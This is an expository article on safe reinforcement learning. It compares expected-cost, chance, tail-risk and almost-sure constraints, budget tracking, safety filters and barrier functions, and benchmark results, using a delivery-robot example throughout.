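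Someone still has to determine the baseline's expected cost, and an error can undermine the whole guarantee. Suppose the operator gives S-OPS a figure of 0.05 collisions per run for the slow route when the true figure is 0.09. Once the robot has learned the true rate for the fast route, the mixing rule sends it fast on 20% of runs. Its expected cost is then 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.132, well over the limit.

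OptPess-LP is more robust to this mistake. It estimates the slow route's cost itself and stays on that route because the estimate never falls below the midpoint of 0.075. The long wait at the start therefore serves as a check on the operator's claim. Neither algorithm can prevent violations if the baseline itself is over the limit, because both run it from the beginning.

### Why not learn in a simulator?

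There is little reason to require safe exploration when a robot can learn in an accurate enough simulator instead of on the street. Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, so the learner can explore freely with a faster method, and only the final policy needs to be safe.

The reply fails when the simulator's costs are off by more than the final policy's margin. If the fast route causes 0.30 collisions per run on the street but only 0.20 in the simulator, the best policy in the simulator takes the fast route on a third of runs. On the street, that policy causes 0.133 collisions per run. The operator can correct it only with data from the street, which means learning on the real system. How often policies transfer well is an empirical question, but an operator who intends to correct the policy after deployment needs a rule for doing so safely.

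It also fails when there is no good simulator, for example of how customers or patients will react to a new policy, and when the task keeps changing after deployment. S-OPS and MA-OPS allow rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, so the robot can adapt to new delivery priorities while staying within the limit. But their guarantees assume that costs come from a fixed distribution. If ice makes every route more dangerous in winter, the old estimates and the old baseline may no longer be safe.

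A simulator can still supply the baseline. Suppose the slow route causes 0.05 collisions in simulation, and the operator has good reason to believe that the real figure is at most 0.02 higher. The operator can then give S-OPS a bound of 0.07, which leaves a known margin of 0.03. On its first real run, the robot can go fast with a probability of about 3%, and it can raise that probability as it collects data on the street.

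## The case for constraints on every run

A steady policy incurs a cost of 0.1 on every run. A gambling policy incurs no cost on 999 runs out of 1,000 and a cost of 100 on the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, so both exactly meet a limit of b = 0.1. But if a cost of 0.1 is a scratch in the paint and a cost of 100 is a death, hardly anyone would call the two policies equally safe.

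The argument for constraining every run is that an expected-cost limit bounds only the average cost, even when a single event can be catastrophic. More data doesn't rule out the gambling policy, because it is already exactly feasible. The primal-dual method also treats the policies alike, since it adjusts its penalty using only the average cost. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give the example of a Mars rover, where one violation could be catastrophic and engineers want more than safety "on average". *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about fuel, because a car can use only the fuel it has on that run, whatever the average across runs.

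An expected-cost limit gives some protection against disasters. If costs are never negative, the chance that a run costs k or more is at most b/k (Markov's inequality). With b = 0.1, a cost of 100 can occur on at most one run in 1,000, which is exactly how often the gambling policy incurs it. Lowering b to 0.0001 would reduce that bound to one in a million, but it would also rule out the steady policy, whose scratches are harmless.

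### Five kinds of limit

Let Z be the total cost of a single run, so that C(π) is the average of Z. The table applies five kinds of constraint to the two policies, with b = 0.1:

| Constraint | Condition | Steady policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average of Z ≤ b | Met | Met |
| Chance constraint | P(Z > b) ≤ β, with β = 0.01 | Met | Met |
| Tail-risk constraint | Average of Z over the worst 1% of runs ≤ b | Met | Broken (average is 10) |
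| Almost-sure limit on total cost | P(Z ≤ b) = 1 | Met | Broken |
| Limit at every step | P(running total ≤ b at every step) = 1 | Met | Broken |

A chance constraint limits how often a run exceeds b but not by how much. The gambling policy would still meet the constraint if its rare cost were a million instead of 100. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) consider chance constraints most useful where there is a clear failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. Where the size of the loss matters, they use the average cost of the worst runs, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

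For the same b, a limit at every step implies an almost-sure limit on the total, which implies the tail-risk constraint. The tail-risk constraint implies the expected-cost limit, because the average over all runs can't exceed the average over the worst ones. It also implies the chance constraint with β = 0.01, because if more than 1% of runs had a total cost above b, the worst 1% would average more than b.

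Only the first of these implications can be reversed, and only when costs are never negative. The running total then never falls, so if it is within the limit at the end, it was within the limit throughout. Refuelling, for example, counts as a negative cost, so a car's net fuel use over a journey may be less than a full tank even though the car would run out of fuel before the first filling station.

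A policy can satisfy either the expected-cost limit or the chance constraint without satisfying the other. If the delivery robot has at most one collision per run, its best policy within the limit has an expected cost of 0.10, so the robot collides on 10% of runs, far above a β of 1%. Conversely, a policy with a cost of 1,000 on one run in 1,000 and zero on the rest meets the chance constraint, but its expected cost is 1, ten times the limit.

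The survey by Wachi and colleagues proves two further relations. The first is that limiting the expected number of unsafe steps in a run also limits the chance of any unsafe step. Paternain and colleagues use this relation for their safety margin. The bound can be far too cautious when unsafe steps occur together. If the gambling policy's cost of 100 stands for 100 unsafe steps in one run, the expected number is 0.1 per run, but the chance of any unsafe step is 0.001.

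The second relation turns an almost-sure limit on total cost into a limit on the cost of each step, equal to the remaining budget. If the limit is 5 and the robot has already used 3, its next step may cost at most 2. The robot can then check whether an action is allowed by looking at its immediate cost, but it still has to avoid situations where every available action costs too much.

A chance constraint should specify whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole run. Paternain and colleagues require the whole run to be safe with high probability, and contrast this with earlier work that considered each step separately. Even if each of 100 independent steps is safe with probability 99%, about 63% of runs contain an unsafe step.

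### Learning from rare events

Chance and tail-risk constraints are harder to train for and test than a limit on the average, because most runs contain no information about the rare event. The gambling policy has about a 90% chance of showing no cost in 100 test runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the usual estimators for both constraints fail when violations are rare. Its alternative uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large cost using the mean and variance of the cost. This method stays stable when costs also vary across ordinary runs, but it can't help with the gambling policy, whose ordinary runs all cost zero.

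*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the worst 10% of runs had an average cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25. Most of these policies also failed the ordinary standard, because their average cost over all runs exceeded the limit. The clearest failure hidden by the average came from the CPO algorithm on one task, where the average cost was 19 over all runs but 139 over the worst 10%.

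Training against the tail did not fix this where hazards were dense. As the penalties grew, the robot stopped earning reward, but the average cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. In simulated running tasks, several methods brought the tail within the limit without losing much reward. This is probably because safe runs with high reward were common in the running tasks but rare in navigation, and a stricter constraint can't produce good behaviour that the learner hardly ever finds.

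### A limit of zero

*SB-TRPO* pursues safety on every run by setting the limit b to 0 in algorithms designed for expected cost. For costs that are never negative, the expected cost is zero if and only if a run has zero cost with probability 1. When the expected cost is zero, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a cost of k or more to 0/k, which is zero for every positive k.

No policy can have an expected cost below zero, so if any policy meets this limit, the slack (the gap between b and the lowest possible expected cost) is exactly zero. The limit can't be tightened either, because no policy can meet a threshold of −Δ. The sample bounds for exact feasibility, which grow as the slack shrinks, give no finite number here. Without further assumptions, a finite sample can't distinguish an event that never happens from one that happens once in a billion runs.

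An ε-feasible policy at b = 0 has an expected cost of at most ε. If each harmful event costs 1, then by Markov's inequality the tolerance ε is also an upper limit on the probability of at least one harmful event during a run.

For the delivery robot to have any policy within a limit of zero, it must be allowed to stay at the depot, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. It then has three choices on each run. The slow route earns 120 units of reward per collision and the fast route only 33, so any tolerance up to 0.05 is best spent on the slow route:

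| Tolerance (ε) | Chance of slow route | Expected reward | Expected collisions in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6 | 500 |

Exact feasibility means the robot never makes a delivery. With ε = 0.02, it makes about 4,000 deliveries in 10,000 runs and causes about 200 collisions. Setting b = 0 makes it clear that every collision counts as a violation, but the operator must still decide how many collisions the deliveries are worth.

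### Why a policy needs a memory

An almost-sure limit can also allow a fixed amount of damage on each run. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), each step causes either one unit of damage or none, and the total damage on a run must stay within a budget B with probability one.

Under an expected-cost limit, a policy can choose its action from the current state alone without losing reward. Castellano and colleagues show that this is not always true when every run must stay within a damage budget of B units. In their example, an agent can go left, which earns 1 unit of reward, causes 1 unit of damage and returns it to the same place, or go right, which ends the run. The best policy goes left B times and then right. A policy without memory must go left with the same probability q every time, and it exceeds the budget with probability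 q^(B+1). This is zero only if q = 0, so the only safe policy without memory always goes right and earns nothing.

An expected-damage limit of 5 allows the memoryless policy to go left with probability 5/6. By this formula, about a third of its runs cause more than 5 units of damage, and about 2% cause more than 20. In the experiment by Castellano and colleagues, the damage from policies of this kind varied widely, while the policy with a budget of 5 caused exactly 5 units on every run. Going left exactly five times would also be optimal under the expected-damage limit, but that limit gives a learner no reason to prefer it to the memoryless policy.

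Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget, K, to the agent's state. K starts at B and falls by one whenever damage occurs. They prove that a policy based only on where the agent is and the current value of K can do as well as one that uses the complete history. The constraint then becomes a rule that damage must never occur when K = 0.

This rule also lets the agent benefit from good luck. If going left causes damage only 60% of the time, the agent can keep going left until it has used its damage budget of 5. It earns at least 5 on every run and about 8.3 on average.

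### Finding the minimal safe budget

An agent with one unit left must know which actions could eventually cost two. Castellano and colleagues define k(s, a) as the smallest budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of finishing within budget, if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. The minimal budgets satisfy

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage(s, a, s′) + min over actions a′ of k(s′, a′)],

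where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if that step could cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum appears because the budget must cover the worst possible outcome, and the minimum because the agent can choose its next action.

Suppose that the robot is leaving the depot and that each unit of damage is a scrape. The main road may cause one scrape and leads to a square, from which the rest of the journey is safe. The back street may also cause one scrape, and on one trip in a thousand it leads to an alley where the robot may get another. The calculation goes like this:

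1. **Start with zero.** Set every minimal budget to 0.
2. **Look one step ahead.** The main road, the back street and the alley each need a budget of 1, because each may cause a scrape.
3. **Update again.** The back street may lead to the alley, which needs a budget of 1, so the back street needs 2. The main road still needs 1.
4. **Stop when nothing changes.** Another update gives the same numbers, so they are a fixed point of the equation.

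A robot with a budget of 1 may take the main road but not the back street. Starting from zero matters because the equation has other solutions, such as the same numbers with 1 added to each. Castellano and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the smallest solution, which gives the true minimal budgets. A policy is safe exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget.

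The one-in-a-thousand figure did not enter the calculation. The learner only has to find out which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. With a simulator that can start in any state, this takes about

(1/μ) × log(2S²A/δ)

samples for each action in each state, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the failure probability. Every possible outcome must have a probability of at least μ. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 20 million samples in total. These samples identify the safe policies but not the one with the highest reward.

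The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about μ, which *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also points out. If the robot's brakes fail once in a million steps, a learner that assumes μ = 0.01 takes about 2,000 samples per action and will almost certainly miss the failure. It then wrongly classifies a policy as safe on every run. Setting μ to one in a million would raise the total to about 200 billion samples. The assumption rules out cases that are too close to decide, as slack does for an expected-cost limit.

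### Larger problems

Tracking the budget is easy when damage comes in whole units, since K has only B + 1 possible values. With arbitrary costs, the number of possible running totals can become enormous. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that the problem then includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Each item's value is a reward and its weight is a cost. A small change in the budget can also abruptly change the best achievable reward. For example, a delivery that uses exactly 10 units of battery is possible with a budget of 10 but not with 9.99.

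With this kind of constraint, the best policy doesn't need to be random, which is useful in practice because nobody has to explain to a customer why chance determined the robot's route. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that for any randomised policy that meets the limit, there is a deterministic policy that also meets it and earns at least as much reward.

Deep-learning methods also track budgets, but with weaker assurance, because a neural network that is given the remaining budget isn't guaranteed to act on it. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested this approach at four settings, and none controlled the worst runs without losing reward. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead learns which states are safe for each remaining budget, and *On Almost Surely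 Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) tracks a budget while a language model writes its answer.

### When no useful policy is always safe

In many physical systems, no useful policy can satisfy an almost-sure constraint. Suppose the robot drives 1 metre from a kerb, and at each step random gusts push it sideways by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. Even if the robot returns to its line after every step, it has about a 3% chance of hitting the kerb at least once in 1,000 steps. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the chance falls to about one in a million. No distance makes the chance zero, because a normal distribution allows gusts of any size.

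Defenders of almost-sure limits can reply that real gusts have a maximum strength, so the problem lies in the model. This reply works if engineers know the maximum. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that known bounds are uncommon in practice and make controllers too cautious. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) likewise finds that demanding certainty under random disturbances often makes behaviour too restrictive or leaves no solution. Almost-sure limits are more realistic for quantities the controller largely determines, such as the number of doses a medical device gives, and least realistic where other people's behaviour matters, as in traffic.

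Control engineers usually respond with a chance constraint, which states the allowed probability of a violation. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) assumes normally distributed noise and limits the probability of leaving the safe region at any point in the run. Within that limit, its controller stays as close as possible to an ordinary controller's actions. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of guarantee for a broader class of noise.

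This reply is much weaker than the original demand. For the delivery robot, a chance constraint that allows a collision on at most 2% of runs has the same solution as ε-feasibility with b = 0 and ε = 0.02. In both cases, the robot takes the slow route with probability 0.4. The two constraints differ when a run can have several harmful events or events of different sizes, as with the gambling policy.

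The stated probability also has to suit the number of runs the operator cares about. At a 2% collision risk per run, the robot has only a 13% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a collision. A 95% chance of no collisions in 10,000 runs would require a limit of about 0.0005% per run, which would allow the robot to leave the depot about once in those 10,000 runs.

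## Filters that block unsafe actions

So far, the delivery robot has only chosen a route for each run. On the street it also makes many small decisions, and a filter that checked each one could make both routes safer. If the filter prevented five out of six collisions on the fast route, the collision rate there would fall from 0.30 to 0.05 per run. The robot could then take the fast route every time, for a reward near 10 instead of 6.8, and stay within the limit of 0.10.

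A safety filter, or shield, takes each action the policy proposes and either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. The policy can be any neural network, trained on reward alone, because the safety argument depends only on the filter.

### Safe now, but already lost

A filter must block actions that make a later violation unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If it is 30 m from a wall, it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with full braking. The filter has to act while the distance is still at least 40 m.

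A filter therefore keeps the system inside a smaller set of states, where every state has an available action that keeps the system in the set. Control engineers call such a set control invariant. For a vehicle with speed v, the largest one contains every state in which the wall is at least v²/10 metres away. Finding this set is the main difficulty in most real problems.

### Shields computed from a model

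If there are finitely many states and a model lists the possible outcomes of every action, a computer can find the lost states by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that violates the constraint.
2. Mark every other state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

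Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. Its speed is the number of squares it covers per step, and it can change its speed by at most one before each move. If the car has a speed of 2 and no free squares ahead, it must still move at least one square and crash, so the computer marks this state as unsafe. If it has a speed of 3 and two free squares ahead, even braking to 2 takes it to the state just marked, so the computer marks this earlier state too. Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, so the shield can always allow one as long as the model is right.

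*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) credits Alshiekh and colleagues with bringing shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. They wrote the safety rules in temporal logic, which can express requirements about the order of events, such as "never enter the crossing before the light is green". According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, one method that automatically builds shields from such rules also improved learning, but it needs prior information about the system.

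The calculation becomes impractical when there are many states. Ten numbers describe the state of a small drone, and allowing each 100 possible values gives 10²⁰ states. The computation for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the equivalent method for continuous systems, also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list of states with a formula, h(x), which is zero or positive inside the chosen set and negative outside it. For the vehicle, h = d − v²/10 works, where d is the distance to the wall and h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

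Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero at h = 0, so h may fall quickly when it is large but may not fall at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore never crosses the boundary. (Some papers count h ≤ 0 as safe, which reverses the signs.)

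For the vehicle, u is the acceleration and h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/5). With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ −5 + 2.5h/v. At 20 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to wall (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |
| 30 | −10 | −6.25, beyond the brakes |

The filter then executes the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal π(x):

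minimise ‖u − π(x)‖², subject to the inequality above and the physical limits on u.

At 60 m, if the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the policy outputs braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the action unchanged. Because the inequality is linear in u, a computer can solve this optimisation quickly enough to repeat it at every step.

Choosing h is harder. Setting h = d, the obvious choice, fails because the distance d changes at the rate −v, whatever the brakes are doing at that instant. The inequality then doesn't depend on u, so the filter can't use it to decide when to brake.

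### Backup controllers

A backup controller avoids the need for a formula. It is a simple emergency policy, such as full braking, that the filter tests in simulation before each action:

1. **Predict** the state after the policy's proposed action.
2. **Simulate** the backup controller from that state for a fixed number of steps.
3. **Allow** the action if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a region where the system can remain safely, such as standing still.
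4. **Otherwise**, run the backup controller.

Suppose the vehicle selects an action once per second and its policy always proposes to hold 20 m/s. At 65 m from the wall, holding speed for one second would leave 45 m, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows it. At 45 m, holding speed would leave only 25 m, so the filter brakes and the vehicle stops 5 m from the wall. The previous check had confirmed that braking from 45 m would work.

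Yun and colleagues combine this idea with a barrier function. Their filter simulates the backup controller from the current state, then limits how quickly the next action may reduce the safety margins along that simulated path. The filter can then make small corrections where the basic method would switch to a full emergency stop.

Only the small final region must be proven safe in advance. The backup controller that steers the system there can be a neural network without a safety proof, because the filter tests it in simulation every time. A poor backup controller makes the filter more restrictive but no less safe, provided that the simulation is accurate.

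### What the guarantees assume

All three methods need a valid model or a bound on its error. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. A filter designed for 5 m/s² would still let it travel at 20 m/s when it is 50 m from the wall. An engineer can design for the worst braking instead, but then the vehicle must also drive more slowly on dry roads.

The model must also include limits on what other people can do. If a pedestrian in the model can step out at any distance in front of the delivery robot, a filter that permits only actions guaranteed to be safe will keep the robot parked.

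The safe set must also be correct. If it accounts only for walls, the filter won't protect cyclists, and if it places a wall 10 m too far away, the filter will brake too late.

Finally, a safe correction must exist at every step, so switching on the filter 30 m from the wall doesn't help. Separate rules can also conflict, for example if the wall requires braking at 5 m/s² but a car close behind makes braking above 3 m/s² dangerous. The review of Lyapunov and barrier functions lists such conflicts as an open problem for barrier filters, along with deadlock, where the system gets stuck. For example, a robot might stay still forever because it keeps trying to move towards its goal and the filter keeps cancelling the move. The method of Yun and colleagues avoids conflicts by using one backup controller that satisfies all the rules, but the system must start in a state from which that controller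 can recover.

If these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers every step of every run, including the first day of training.

### When the filter has to learn the model

In February 2026, Goodall tested a backup filter for systems whose dynamics are initially unknown. The filter learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Around each predicted state, it computes a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability, instead of computing a single simulated path. An action passes only if all these regions stay within the safe set and the last one lies where the backup controller is known to be safe.

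On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step. Over 1,000 steps the total risk is at most 0.10, so the theorem guarantees a safe run with probability at least 0.90. Checking each action for this level of risk by random simulation, with 99% confidence, would take about 46,000 samples. The Gaussian process avoids this sampling by calculating the regions directly.

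Goodall ran the method on ten simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the measured probability of safety was 1.000 on every task, compared with guarantees of 0.90 to 0.99. CPO, a standard algorithm for expected-cost limits, reached between 0.90 and 1.00. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost, fell to zero on four tasks. However, neither algorithm had access to a backup controller or a known safe region.

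The perfect score excludes early training, when violations occurred and the Gaussian process did not yet have enough data to estimate its uncertainty correctly. The theorem assumes a well-calibrated model, so it doesn't apply to this period, when a robot learning on a street would most need protection.

The theorem also assumes that the predicted states are normally distributed. When Goodall checked this on the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the predictions failed a normality test at every step from the twelfth onwards. With 5,000 samples, such a test can detect departures too small to matter, and the final policies had no constraint violations. Still, the failed tests make the theorem's stated probability less certain.

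### When the barrier is learned

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the engineer's formula with a learned one. The policy adapts to new tasks from its record of earlier episodes, without further training. The barrier for an action is the remaining cost budget minus the predicted future cost. As a precaution, the filter uses the highest of four predictions of that cost.

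Kwon and colleagues compared hard blocking, which rejects actions with a negative barrier, with soft blocking, which makes those actions less likely. If the remaining budget is 3 and the predicted cost is 5, the barrier is 3 − 5 = −2, and soft blocking multiplies the action's weight by e⁻², or about 0.14. If every candidate action has a negative barrier, hard blocking picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

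The two versions performed similarly on most of the five benchmarks. On SafetyHalfCheetah, a simulated running task, hard blocking led to higher cost and higher reward than the soft version. The model's prediction error on this task was about five times as large as on any other benchmark. Kwon and colleagues suggest that small errors moved actions across the threshold, so the filter blocked safe actions and allowed costly ones. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

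The cost predictions were not reliably cautious either. A cautious prediction should be at least the cost of the next step plus the predicted cost after it. Across the benchmarks, the predictions failed a version of this check on 10% to 30% of steps.

The soft filter still helped on SafetyAnt, another running task, where it reduced the average cost per episode from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised reward by 31% compared with the unfiltered policy. But the limit in these tests is on average cost, and Kwon and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for whole episodes. Even a rule that blocks every action with a negative barrier can allow violations if its predictions are wrong.

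### Are filters too cautious?

Goodall's results give some support to the complaint that filters reduce performance too much. In one task, a cart has to reach a target speed without dropping the pole balanced on it. The filtered policy earned a reward of 30.7, while CPO earned 152 and was safe 98% of the time. On Hopper, the filter overrode the policy at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The robot earned 1,000, the full reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, but apparently almost nothing for moving forward.

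Goodall attributes the Hopper result to the backup controller and the small region where it was known to be safe. If the backup controller can recover from only a few states, the filter must keep the system close to those states. In June 2026, Yun and colleagues tested whether a better backup controller would help. They trained one by rewarding it only for reaching the final region safely, with a larger reward for arriving sooner.

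Their harder test used a simulated drone that had to follow a vertical loop while staying below 3 m. The top of the loop was at 3.5 m, so following it perfectly would break the limit. They trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable penalty (SAC-Lagrangian) | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 |
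| Large fixed penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| Barrier function designed by hand | 100% | 3.71 |
| Switching to a backup controller | 100% | 1.99 |
| New filter, backup designed by hand | 100% | 1.34 |
| New filter, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 |

The learned backup could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the learned backup raised this share from 35.5% to 69.3%. With more room to fly, the drone followed the loop much more closely and had no violations in 10,000 episodes.

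Much of the filters' caution therefore came from poor backup controllers, and better ones can reduce it. But the policy trained with the large fixed penalty followed the loop more closely than every filter except the one with the learned backup, and its worst violation was 4 mm. An operator who can tolerate occasional violations of a few millimetres may not need a filter.

The new filter takes about 0.6 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, so speed is not a major obstacle. Its proof requires known dynamics with no random disturbances, which is the bigger limitation. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the filter on a physical drone.

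### Policies that depend on the filter

A policy that always trains with a filter may never learn to be safe without one. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained drone policy, none of its episodes were safe. The task exaggerates this effect because the reward encourages the drone to fly above the ceiling. But the underlying policies in Goodall's method were also unsafe at the end of training, even though the method ends simulated practice runs at the first violation and gives no reward after it.

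This dependence does no harm while the filter works, because the guarantee does not rely on the policy. But if a sensor fails or someone switches the filter off to improve performance, the policy provides no second layer of protection. A good safety record with the filter does not show what will happen without it.

One way to avoid this dependence is to train without the filter and add it afterwards. When Yun and colleagues did this, every episode was safe, but the drone's tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when the policy was trained with the filter. The policy had learned to plan for actions that the filter then changed.

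### Training inside the environment or through the filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train with a filter that picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposes.

One way to train a policy with a filter is to treat the filter as part of the environment. If the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² and the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead, the learner records the result of braking as the result of the proposed acceleration. This works with any standard learning algorithm.

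The other approach is to train through the filter by treating it as the last layer of the policy network. The learner then calculates how changing the proposed action would change the corrected action. This gives the learner direct information about the filter but takes more computation.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same under both approaches. For some common algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of each state, the training updates are also identical. For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, the two approaches can lead to different results.

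Both approaches lose information when the filter intervenes. At 60 m from the wall, the filter replaces proposals to hold speed or to accelerate at 5 m/s² with braking at 2.5 m/s², so both proposals earn the same reward. If the best action is to brake at 4 m/s², a policy that proposes acceleration gets no signal that it should brake harder, because small changes to its proposal have no effect.

This signal is exactly zero when the learner trains through the filter. When the filter is part of the environment, the learner relies on a neural network's estimate of future reward. A perfect estimate would be flat across all the corrected proposals, but an imperfect one may still slope in a useful direction. Markgraf and colleagues found in experiments that the loss of information did more harm when the learner trained through the filter.

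The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. Changing a proposal from 1 to −2.5 m/s² gives a penalty of 12.25 times a chosen weight, while changing it from 0 gives 6.25 times that weight. This pushes the policy towards safe actions, which should also make it less dependent on the filter.

When the filter is part of the environment, engineers subtract this penalty from the reward, so the policy also learns to avoid situations that will need corrections later. When training through the filter, they have usually penalised only the current correction. In one example, the policy then stopped at the edge of the safe actions without reaching the best one. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second network to predict future penalties. With remedies like this, training through the filter matched or outperformed the improved version of training with the filter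 in the environment across a range of tasks.

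## Zero violations in training, testing and the real world

A filter can protect a robot only if engineers have a model accurate enough to check the robot's actions against. Many learned policies have no such protection. They are neural networks trained to keep a cost low, and researchers measure their safety by running them and counting violations.

### What the benchmarks measure

Much of this counting is done in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, push objects or run without entering hazards or breaking a speed limit. The cost is typically the number of steps on which the robot breaks the rule, and a common limit on this cost is 25 per episode. Papers usually report the average cost over many episodes near the end of training and across several training runs.

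A policy can meet such a limit and still violate the constraint often. *SB-TRPO* therefore also reports the share of episodes with no violation at all. Its algorithm is designed to reach zero cost. At each update, it calculates the largest cost reduction that a small policy change could achieve, requires 75% of that reduction, and raises reward as far as these limits allow. An idealised version provably converges to zero cost in finite problems where a zero-cost policy exists.

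The table compares the practical version with CPO, which also had a limit of zero. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| Task | *SB-TRPO*: clean episodes | Cost | Reward | CPO: clean episodes | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 0.28 | 7.5 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 8.0 | 0.43 | 77% | 5.8 | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 71% | 14 | 0.53 | 93% | 4.2 | −1.4 |
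| Point Goal | 68% | 18 | 2.4 | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 18 | 2.1 | 82% | 13 | −0.89 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 0.00028 | 860 | 100% | 0.0 | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 0.87 | 49 | 99% | 0.016 | −3.8 |

On Car Goal, the new algorithm's average cost of 18 would meet the usual limit of 25, but about one in three episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 53. CPO had more episodes without violations on several tasks, but its reward was negative on five of the seven tasks, so it avoided violations largely by not doing what the tasks required. None of the eleven methods compared avoided violations in more than 93% of episodes on any of the four push and goal tasks.

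A score of 100% does not always mean zero violations. On Hopper Velocity, the share of episodes without a violation rounds to 100%, but the average cost is slightly above zero, so the robot must have broken the speed limit at least once.

Training the older algorithms with a cost limit of 15 instead of 0 did not help much. On the easier tasks, they became less safe without gaining substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, they gained some reward but became considerably less safe. *SB-TRPO* attributes part of the remaining gap to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect every method, and recommends adding safeguards when the policy is deployed.

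Final scores also don't show how an algorithm behaved during training. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) propose reporting how often a learner breaks the limit during training and how quickly it gets back within the limit after a violation. Two algorithms with the same final cost could differ greatly on both measures.

### The safety paradox

As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of constraint violations. The learner's estimate of which situations are dangerous then gets worse, and the policy that relies on it may become less safe again. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the "safety paradox" in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

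The estimate is a number F for each state:

F(x) = the average of γ^N over runs that start in state x,

where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is the discount factor. A run that never violates the constraint counts as zero. F is therefore 1 in a state that already breaks the rule and 0 in a state from which the policy is always safe. With γ = 0.97, the value in the experiments, a certain violation ten steps ahead gives F = 0.74.

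Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the relative error when a learner estimates F from sample runs. The bound grows with the spread in the number of steps before the first violation. It also grows when violations happen later, because F is then smaller, so the same absolute error is a larger fraction of it. They also prove that, under certain conditions, this spread is larger for a safer policy.

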